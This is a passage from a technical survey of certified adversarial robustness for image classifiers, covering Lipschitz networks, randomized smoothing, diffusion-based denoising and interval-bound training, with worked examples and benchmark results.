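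Adding parameters doesn't always help when training data are limited. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt had higher certified accuracy than the 64-million-parameter version at 36/255, but its certified accuracy was 2.6 points lower at 108/255. Hu and colleagues found that enlarging the network further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. This is a form of overfitting, and adding generated images reduced it.

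### Does the limit cost expressive power?

A common objection is that a network with a built-in sensitivity limit can't represent good classifiers. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that such limits reduce accuracy on clean images and rule out standard pretrained networks. They leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious images.

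The limit on L can't fully explain the lost accuracy. Dividing all the logits of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with L = 1 and exactly the same labels, so its clean accuracy is unchanged. Its gaps shrink by the same factor, so its certificates remain tiny. Accuracy falls when the network is also trained to have wide gaps. The billion-parameter LipNeXt had 55.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 40.2% when trained for a radius of 1. Both versions had the same design and limit on L, so the difference came from the training settings, chiefly the target radius.

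Limiting every layer separately is stricter than limiting the whole network, and for years it seemed to rule out some functions, such as |x|, particularly with ReLU. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with L = 1, though under limits suited to ℓ∞. Murari and colleagues proved a similar result for residual ReLU networks with a single output. The case of multiple outputs, which includes classifiers with one output per class, remained open.

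*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, November 2026) settled this question for ℓ2 with a computer-checked proof. Plain ReLU networks whose weight matrices all have a spectral norm of at most 1 can approximate any function with L = 1, with any number of outputs, as closely as desired on any bounded region. The construction turns the input into the desired output through J small steps. Each step multiplies the result by cos(90°/J), so the final output is scaled by cos(90°/J)^J. This factor is 88% for 10 steps and about 99% for 100.

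Goujon's theorem answers the objection only in principle. Each small step takes many layers, the proof doesn't limit the depth or width required, and it doesn't show that training can find such a network. LipNeXt gives better practical evidence, since its certified accuracy kept rising with width when there was enough data. So earlier networks did poorly partly because of their size and the computation needed to train them. It is uncertain how far the remaining gap to ordinary networks can close, because some of the lost accuracy comes from requiring the radius itself.

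### When rounding breaks the proof

The certificate's proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and their estimate of L can be wrong. The usual method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a check by Tobler and colleagues that exposed errors in the original GloRo program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

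Rounding inside the network can also invalidate a certificate whose L is correct. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested an exact-arithmetic certifier on networks that run in the usual 32-bit format. He found false certificates for all three networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, his search found none for any test image. In a 16-bit format, false certificates appeared at radii up to about 0.009, still well below 36/255.

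An attacker who can edit the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every value leaving the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and L stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors in the large intermediate values overwhelm the small differences between logits. The altered network kept 98.33% clean accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 24 of them. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. Murray's certifier, which adds a proven allowance for rounding, rejected all of these false certificates.

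## What margin can be guaranteed by classifying noisy copies of an image?

A Lipschitz network's certificate depends on limits on its layers, which rule out most standard designs. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds different random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the copies through an ordinary network (the base classifier), and returns the most common label.

Each pixel value in each copy changes by an independent random amount drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is the ideal version of this vote, taken over all possible noise instead of a finite number of copies. After a small change to the image, the new cloud of noisy copies still overlaps most of the old one, so the vote shares can't change much. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image with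 σ = 0.25, the noise typically has an ℓ2 length of about 14, while the certified radii are below 1.

Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind and used it to train the first certified ImageNet classifier. Li and colleagues then proved a larger radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

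### The radius and why it holds

Let pA be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and pB the share that get the runner-up. Then no perturbation changes the smoothed classifier's label if its ℓ2 length is below

certified radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

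With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(pA). To prove it, Cohen and colleagues fix a perturbation δ and ask which base classifier with a given pA would lose the most votes when the image moves by δ. This worst-case classifier makes all its mistakes as far as possible in the direction of δ, because the move raises the probability of a noisy copy landing there by the largest factor. It is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For its vote share to be pA, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the image, so moving the image exactly that far in the direction of δ ties the vote. Any other base classifier with the same pA keeps at least as many votes after the same move.

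For more than two classes, the general formula follows from a sensitivity limit like those in the previous section. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves the formula by showing that a perturbation of length r can change Φ⁻¹ of any class's vote share by at most r/σ. The leader's value falls by at most r/σ and the runner-up's rises by at most r/σ, so they can't meet until r reaches σ/2 times their original difference.

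The worst-case linear classifier also shows that nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone. If the base classifier is linear and has two classes, smoothing leaves its labels unchanged and the certified radius equals the margin.

In practice, most certificates set pB to 1 − pA even when there are many classes, as if all the other votes went to one class. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.64 when pA is 0.90 and 1.16 when pA is 0.99. This shortcut can give a much smaller radius than the full formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the shortcut certifies nothing when pA is at most one half, although the full formula still can. For example, if the top class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5.

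### Certifying with a finite number of votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. The computer classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts the votes for the candidate. It needs new copies because a label that won the first vote may have won partly by luck.
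3. From the count, it calculates a lower confidence bound on pA, a value that exceeds the true pA with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, it returns the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

The confidence bound reduces the radius only slightly when many noisy copies are classified. If 99% of 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius falls from 1.16 to about 1.15. If 99% of only 1,000 copies agree, the radius falls to about 0.99.

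The number of copies matters much more when the votes are unanimous. Even if all n copies agree, the sample supports a pA of at most 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies that is about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Certified accuracy therefore falls abruptly to zero at a radius of about 0.95 when σ is 0.25, and at about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.2σ, and with 100 it is 1.5σ. Raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

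Predicting a label without a radius takes far fewer copies. The computer counts the votes and abstains unless the leading label's margin over the runner-up would be unlikely if the two were equally probable. With 100 copies split between two labels and an error probability of 0.001, the narrowest sufficient vote is 67 to 33. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

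### How much noise to add

For a given pA, a larger σ gives a larger certified radius, but more noise also lowers pA. Suppose an image has one pixel and the base classifier gives the correct label only within a distance of 1 on either side. The best possible radius is then 1. With 100,000 copies, the certified radius is typically 0.38 for σ = 0.1, 0.76 for σ = 0.2 and 0.83 for σ = 0.5, but only 0.46 for σ = 1. With σ = 1.5, fewer than half of the copies land in the correct region, so no radius can be certified.

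*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses this effect for decision regions shaped like balls and cones in many dimensions. Smoothing shrinks these regions more as σ grows, and narrow ones vanish first. The largest radius that any σ can certify at the centre of a ball also falls as the number of dimensions rises.

Smoothing can still work on large pictures. Cohen and colleagues note that a larger version of the same picture can tolerate more noise. Replacing each four-by-four block of pixels with its average, for instance, cuts the noise to a quarter. A picture four times as wide and high can therefore tolerate four times the σ, and its certified radius grows in proportion.

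Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.

### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images classifies noisy ones poorly, so the margins it can certify are small. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added Gaussian noise, using the same σ as in certification. This helps the network classify more of the noisy copies correctly, but the training doesn't include adversarial perturbations.

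Salman and colleagues added one. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier during training and then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image. The vote has no useful gradient, so the attack uses the probability that the network gives the correct class, averaged over the noisy copies, and tries to raise

−log( the average probability of the correct class )

Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm can favor a different perturbation than averaging the logarithms. Suppose that, on two noisy copies, perturbation P lowers the correct class's probability to 0.4 on both, while Q leaves it at 0.98 on one and lowers it to 0.02 on the other. P does more harm to the smoothed classifier, because its average probability is 0.4 and Q's is 0.5. But an attack that maximizes the average loss, where each loss is −log of the probability, would select Q,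 because its average loss is 1.97 and P's is 0.92. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack of that kind and found it ineffective.

SmoothAdv runs PGD or DDN with up to eight noisy copies per image. It raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at a radius of 1. On ImageNet it reached 56% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for noise alone. Salman and colleagues trained many networks and reported the best at each radius, which makes these figures slightly optimistic. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. Training with a weak attack may lead to smaller certificates but can't produce false ones, so it is less dangerous here than in methods that can only be tested with attacks.

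### MACER

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, dropped the attack and put the certified radius itself into the loss. For each image, MACER classifies several noisy copies (16 on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet) and averages the class probabilities. Let q_y be the average for the correct class and q_r the highest average for any rival. The loss is

−log q_y + λ × (σ/2) × max(0, γ − [Φ⁻¹(q_y) − Φ⁻¹(q_r)])

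The first term is the cross-entropy. The second is a hinge on the certified radius and applies only to images that the averaged probabilities classify correctly. The constant λ balances the two. MACER uses probabilities in training because a vote count changes in jumps and gives no gradient. A closely related theorem guarantees a radius for a classifier that averages probabilities, but the final certificate still uses votes.

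The hinge keeps training stable, because Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep near 0 and 1, and maximising the radius without a limit would produce enormous gradients. Zhai and colleagues set γ to 8, which corresponds to a radius of 4σ. That is slightly more than 100,000 unanimous votes can certify, so the loss favours increasing an image's radius until it is about as large as the test can certify.

MACER's hinge uses an estimated lower bound on the margin and, unlike MMA's, doesn't depend on an attack finding the nearest boundary point. The estimate is rough with only 16 noisy copies of the image.

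These are Zhai and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. The average certified radius counts misclassified images as zero.

| Training | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Average certified radius | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | 0.416 | 1.3 hours |
| SmoothAdv | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | 0.538 | 82.9 hours |
| MACER | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 0.556 | 61.6 hours |

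MACER does better than SmoothAdv at small radii but worse at a radius of 0.75. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, MACER's average certified radius was 0.544, compared with 0.528 for SmoothAdv, and it trained in 118 hours instead of 193.

### Raising the average by giving up hard images

Zhai and colleagues introduced the average certified radius to reduce the curve of certified accuracy against radius to one number, and later work adopted it widely. It is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's mean margin, so it too can be large even when some images have small margins.

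Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that the average certified radius can rank a useless classifier above a useful one. In an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1, a classifier that always gives the same label has a pA of 1 on every image. It gets half of the images right, each with the largest radius that the sample allows. A second classifier gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With 100 copies per image, the second classifier has the higher average radius, 0.756 against 0.750. With 100,000 copies, the useless classifier has the higher average, about 1.9 against 1.3.

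Improvements on easy images can raise the average radius a lot because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, and an image with a pA below one half adds nothing to the average. Training on the radius is also biased toward easy images. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives every noisy copy of an image the same probabilities. When the correct class has a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.999, a small increase in the logit gap lowers cross-entropy about 400 times faster but increases the radius only about twice as fast.

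Sun and colleagues found the expected pattern in published methods. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, noise training gave 68.7% clean accuracy and an average certified radius of 0.562. CAT-RS had the highest average radius of the earlier methods, 0.757, but its clean accuracy was 62.3%. They then built a method that deliberately favors easy images. It discards images with a low pA partway through training, samples the remaining ones more often if their radius is large, and searches for noise that makes the network misclassify easy images. Its average radius was 0.760, a new record, with 59.3% clean accuracy.

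However, giving up on hard images did little harm to average accuracy by itself. When Sun and colleagues made only that change to training, clean accuracy was 68.4% and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 45.7% to 49.5%. Most of the lost clean accuracy came from the search for adversarial noise. Training on an image that the network will never classify correctly may waste capacity, since that image can't be certified. The harm depends on which images the network fails to learn. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that never learns certain faces, a failure that a high average accuracy would conceal.

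Their tests also put SmoothAdv ahead of MACER, reversing the earlier result. With σ = 0.25, SmoothAdv's average was 0.544 and MACER's was 0.529, and SmoothAdv also led at the two higher noise levels. The average for noise training, with four noisy copies per image, was 0.486, up from 0.416 in Zhai and colleagues' comparison. MACER therefore still improves on noise training, but by less than first reported, and its advantages over SmoothAdv are mainly speed and accuracy at small radii.

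Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. They also suggest publishing the distribution of pA over the test set, so that methods can be compared regardless of the number of noisy copies. If one classifier has more images than another above every pA threshold from 0.5 to 1, it is better at any sample size. Both proposals show the full curve that the average reduces to a single number, and recent methods still show real gains at large radii.

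### A denoiser in front of the classifier

The base classifier can be any function, including one that first cleans the image. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) certified ordinary pretrained classifiers by training a denoiser to go in front of them. On ImageNet, the method certified only 33% of images at a radius of 0.5.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise at many levels. A diffusion model takes as input a mixture √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise, where a depends on the stage of the diffusion process. Multiplying a noisy copy by √a gives the right mixture for the stage where (1 − a)/a = σ². The model then estimates the clean image, and an ordinary classifier labels it.

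Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model once per copy instead of through the usual hundreds of small steps. The full process adds fresh noise at each step and generates realistic details that weren't in the original, which can change the image's class. Training the diffusion model on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 copies with σ = 0.5, a classifier was 72.3% accurate when a normal diffusion model denoised the copies first, and 60.1% accurate when the diffusion model had been trained only on that noise level.

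The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each figure uses the best σ for its radius, so a row doesn't describe a single classifier.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv, as listed by Zhai and colleagues | 56% | 43% | 27% | 20% |
| MACER | 57% | 43% | 25% | 14% |
| Diffusion model, no retraining (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
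| Diffusion model, training on hard cases | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Carlini and colleagues' system gained 14 points at a radius of 0.5 and had 82.8% clean accuracy, without any training for robustness. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's 22.4% is less than half of the diffusion system's 54.3%, but the classifier behind the diffusion model had learned from more images. Extra data seems not to explain the whole gap, since a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 63.8% on that dataset at a radius of 0.5 after fine-tuning on denoised images, and one pretrained on a larger dataset reached 65.5%.

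The advantage disappears at large radii, because even a single denoising step can produce a picture of the wrong class when the noise is heavy. Two later methods address this by fine-tuning the classifier. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, leave out denoised pictures that the classifier no longer recognises, on the grounds that training on them with the original label does harm. Certified accuracy at a radius of 2 rose from 29.5% to 39.4%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, instead adjust the noise to make the denoised pictures harder to classify, then train on those pictures.

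Hedayatnia and colleagues' results, in the last row of the table, are the highest, but they used only 100 test images. The standard error is between 4 and 5 points, so a gain of a few points could be chance. In their own tests, plain fine-tuning on denoised images already gave 68%, 59%, 39% and 22% at the four radii. Fine-tuning clearly helps at large radii, but the evidence for either specialized fine-tuning method is weaker.

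Using a single σ for all images still forces a choice between small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed classifier to set σ for each image. The theorem requires σ to stay constant around the image, so the second classifier's output must also be certified, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy was 60.6% at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1 and 17.0% at 2. With σ fixed at 0.5, certified accuracy was higher at the first two radii, 64.4% and 52.4%, but zero at 2. Varying σ therefore lets one system cover a wider range of radii, but it doesn't match the best fixed σ at every radius.

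### Cost and the scope of the proof

Every certificate takes thousands of passes through the network. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system handles 825 noisy copies per second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes, and the full test set takes two weeks on one processor. A prediction with 100 copies takes much less computation, but still 100 times as much as running the base classifier once.

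*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making certification nearly ten times faster by using a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise. This approximation can be wrong, like the linear estimates in the early margin methods, so the faster method may not give a strict guarantee.

The usual certificate also has a small chance of being false. With an error probability of 0.001 per image, the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is up to about ten. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the base classifier may have tiny margins. In use, the smoothed classifier's label comes from a vote over a finite number of noisy copies. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still bring that vote close to a tie and make the system abstain.

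Certified accuracy on one test set doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on other images. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) certified the same smoothed network on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images in the same format. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 39.17% on CIFAR-10 and 23.95% on CIFAR-10.1.

Gaussian smoothing gives weak guarantees in ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes all d pixel values by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. Cohen and colleagues proved that no calculation from the vote shares alone can certify a perturbation with an ℓ2 length greater than R. Larger images can be classified under more noise, but √d grows just as fast, so the ℓ∞ radius doesn't increase.

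On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. SmoothAdv certifies about 24% of images at that radius, whereas the ℓ∞ distance networks in the previous section certified 40.06%. On ImageNet, even 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. Reaching that radius with 100,000 noisy copies would require a σ of at least 1.6, and every copy would have to get the same label.

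## What does training on bounds for a whole region of inputs guarantee?

Gaussian smoothing gives weak guarantees in ℓ∞, where the allowed perturbations form a box with one interval per pixel. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries these intervals through the network layer by layer, computing a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. It ends with the lowest logit gap that the intervals allow for each rival class. If all these gaps are above zero, no perturbation within the budget changes the label. The proof applies to ordinary ReLU networks and doesn't depend on sampling.

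### Intervals in a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. One hidden unit computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and a second computes ReLU(x1 + x2). The logit gap is the second unit's output minus twice the first's.

| Quantity | Value at the image | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x2 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Difference unit | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
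| Sum unit | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Logit gap | 0.6 | 0 to 1.2 |

IBP's lower bound on the gap is 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0, so IBP can't rule out a tie, although the gap never falls below 0.2. The bound is too low because IBP combines the sum unit's smallest value with the difference unit's largest value, and no single input produces both. The sum unit is 0.8 only at (0.5, 0.3), where the difference unit is 0.2. The difference unit is 0.4 only at (0.7, 0.3), where the sum unit is 1.0.

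The same error is visible in the weights. Raising x1 raises the gap at a rate of 1 through the sum unit and lowers it at a rate of 2 through the difference unit, so the net rate is −1. IBP adds the sizes of the two rates and gets 3. For x2 the two effects have the same sign, so IBP's rate of 3 is correct. As the budget grows, the IBP bound therefore falls at a rate of 6, while the true minimum falls at a rate of 4. The margin is 0.6/4 = 0.15, but IBP can certify only radii below 0.6/6 = 0.1.

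For a whole layer, the computer multiplies the centres of the intervals by the weight matrix, and their half-widths by the same matrix with all the minus signs removed. ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. But the bounds get looser with each layer, and *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods of this kind, cites work showing that the looseness grows exponentially with depth.

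### Training on the worst case the intervals allow

IBP training takes the lowest logit the bounds allow for the correct class and the highest they allow for every other class, then reduces the cross-entropy computed from those logits. This cross-entropy is an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the region, whereas the loss at a PGD perturbation is a lower bound on the worst loss. In the two-class example, the true worst loss is 0.60 and the IBP loss is 0.69. A low IBP loss on the training images does not guarantee anything about other images, so each test image needs its own bounds.

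Training can lower the IBP loss by moving the decision boundary away from the image or by removing paths that cancel each other. If the network computed 3x2 − x1 in a single layer, its decision boundary would be the same, but the intervals would give the exact minimum of 0.2. Training therefore favours weights that give tight interval bounds, and this can over-regularise the network, restricting it so much that it fits the data badly. Training also tends to switch units off, because a ReLU whose input is negative over the whole region adds no width to the intervals.

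Training on bounds greatly reduces clean accuracy when the perturbation budget is large. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different methods. Clean accuracy was 91.27% with ordinary training, 78.71% with adversarial training at 8/255, and 48.51% with IBP at 8/255. About 70% of the total drop therefore came with the switch from training on attacks to training on bounds.

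They also measured how tight the trained networks' intervals were by dividing the width of the best possible bound by the width of the IBP bound. In the two-input example, this ratio is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. At small budgets, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest intervals, with ratios close to zero. So these networks keep many cancelling paths, and a method other than IBP has to certify them. At large budgets, the pattern was much less clear.

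### Tighter bounds, harder training

A linear relaxation keeps track of the cancellation. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it, so that the final bound is a linear function of the pixels. With a budget of 0.2 in the example, the input of the difference unit runs from −0.2 to 0.6. Over that interval, ReLU(a) is never above the line 0.75a + 0.15. Putting the line in place of the ReLU gives

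logit gap ≥ 2.5·x2 − 0.5·x1 − 0.3

The lowest value of the right-hand side in the box is −0.2, which here equals the true minimum. IBP gives −0.6.

Tighter bounds usually don't produce better networks on the standard benchmarks. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the loss surface, citing work that found tighter bounds make it less smooth, with jumps and greater sensitivity to small changes in the weights. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation for the final output. In Mao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was higher than IBP's at a perturbation size of 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) and lower at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%).

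### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

SABR, by Müller and colleagues, also uses interval bounds, but on a smaller box. It runs PGD, then centres a box of radius τε on the perturbed image, with τ between 0 and 1, and shifts the box if it extends outside the allowed region. In the example at a budget of 0.1, PGD finds (0.7, 0.3). With τ = 0.5, the shifted box runs from 0.6 to 0.7 in x1 and from 0.3 to 0.4 in x2. The difference unit is then at most 0.4 and the sum unit at least 0.9, so the lower bound on the gap is 0.1, halfway between IBP's 0 and the true 0.2.

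A bound computed over only a small box inside the region is not guaranteed to hold for the full region, because the worst perturbation may lie outside the box. Training can still use this bound as long as a later check provides the guarantee.

MTL-IBP mixes the two kinds of loss directly:

loss = (1 − α) × PGD loss + α × IBP loss

CC-IBP mixes the logit gaps instead of the losses, and TAPS uses intervals for the early layers and PGD for the later ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives the IBP loss in MTL-IBP a weight α of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.004 at 2/255. Even this small weight makes a large difference to what a verifier can prove.

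The newest methods add a teacher, a network that has already been adversarially trained. De Palma's CC-Dist extends CC-IBP by also pulling the values in the new network's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised mean certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. At 8/255 it raised clean accuracy by a percentage point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs.

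In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) keep the IBP loss and replace the PGD loss. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the network to give the perturbed image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. These probabilities set a finite target for the gap between two logits, whereas cross-entropy with a single correct label always rewards a wider gap. For example, if the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the target gap between their logits is log 8, or about 2.1.

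### Proving the result after training

A separate program, the verifier, tries to certify the finished network one test image at a time. De Palma's setup first tries IBP and a linear relaxation, and also runs PGD, since a successful attack shows that the network is not robust at that image. If neither a proof nor an attack succeeds, the verifier uses branch-and-bound. It picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately. In each case that unit is exactly linear, so the bounds tighten.

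In the example at a budget of 0.12, the IBP lower bound on the gap is −0.12, so it doesn't prove that the label stays the same. Splitting into two cases on the difference unit does. If x1 is at least x2, the gap is 3·x2 − x1, which is at least 0.12. If x1 is smaller, the difference unit is zero and the gap is the sum, which is at least 0.76. The gap is positive in both cases, so the label can't change.

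Each split can double the number of cases. Verifiers therefore stop after a time limit, often 600 or 1,000 seconds per image, and count an unfinished image as uncertified, so certified accuracy depends partly on the verifier. The original MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had 51.35% certified accuracy with fast bounds alone and 63.24% with branch-and-bound. At 8/255, where training had already made the intervals tight, branch-and-bound added less than a percentage point.

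Compared with adversarial training, training on bounds mainly makes margins easier to prove. At 2/255, De Palma's CC-Dist network kept 70.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its adversarially trained teacher kept 73.26%. On the first 500 test images, however, the verifier certified 64.4% for CC-Dist and 1.2% for the teacher. The teacher probably has more images with margins above 2/255, but the verifier can't prove it in the time allowed.

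For networks with certificates, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack give close lower and upper bounds on the share of images with margins above the perturbation budget. AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 network has 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the true share is known to within 3.3 points. At 8/255 the figures are 35.84% and 36.69%.

### Enlarging the certified region around each image

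The losses so far measure whether the classifier is safe against every perturbation within a fixed budget. Other methods calculate a certified radius for each image and train the classifier to increase it, which makes them the provable counterparts of MMA and DyART.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Each image lies in a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, where this holds. Inside it, the formula for linear classifiers gives the distance to the decision boundary. The certified radius is the smaller of that distance and the distance to the nearest side of the region. In the example, the decision boundary is 0.15 away, but the difference unit switches off where x1 = x2, which is 0.1 away, so the certified radius is 0.1.

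The method, called MMR, penalises images for which these distances are short. Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, report that even robust networks have linear regions so small that the resulting radii are nearly useless as certificates. Training to enlarge the radii still helps, because other verifiers can then certify more images.

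Liu and colleagues replaced the exact linear regions with a linear relaxation over the whole budget. With one linear lower bound for each rival class, the points where all the bounds are positive form a polyhedron around the image, and no adversarial example can lie in the part of it within the budget. If d is the distance from the image to the nearest side, then

certified radius = the smaller of ε and d

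The relaxation calculated earlier for a budget of 0.2 has a lower bound of 0.4 at the image, and its weights have an ℓ1 norm of 3, so d is 0.4/3, or about 0.133. The polyhedron therefore certifies a radius of about 0.133, close to the true margin of 0.15, while a verifier that only checks whether the whole budget is safe would certify nothing. A smaller budget makes the relaxation tighter but also caps the radius. In this example, a budget of 0.15 is ideal and certifies the full margin.

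For training, Liu and colleagues add a hinge penalty on these distances, called polyhedral envelope regularisation (PER):

penalty = γ × the sum of max(0, 1 − d/α) over the T nearest sides

The constant γ sets the penalty's strength, and α is the target for the distance d, which is negative if the lower bound is below zero at the image. The penalty resembles Elsayed and colleagues' hinge, but the smaller of ε and d never exceeds the true margin, whereas their linear estimate could. The penalty takes a lot of computation, so training applies it to a random part of each batch. A variant adds adversarial training and measures d from the PGD-perturbed image instead of the clean one.

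These are Liu and colleagues' results for a small network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, converted from error rates. An exact verifier produced the certified figures, and the PER rows use the interval-based version of the relaxation, which needs less computation.

| Training | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 72.96% | 11.50% |
| Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation | 60.73% | 52.00% |
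| MMR | 65.41% | 39.00% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 64.64% | 45.80% |
| PER | 70.66% | 45.13% |
| PER with adversarial training | 73.34% | 52.13% |

PER with adversarial training certifies about as many images as Wong and Kolter's method, which trains on the bound for the full budget, and has clean accuracy 12.6 percentage points higher. The hinge is a likely reason for the higher accuracy, since it stops penalizing an image once the image is safe enough.

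The advantage disappears at large budgets. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, PER with adversarial training and the tighter relaxation had 96.48% certified accuracy, against 96.10% for CROWN-IBP. At 0.4, it had 79.88%, against 81.42%. A larger budget lets more units switch on or off, which loosens the relaxation. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that larger budgets make the loss surface harder to train on.

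### Adaptive certified training

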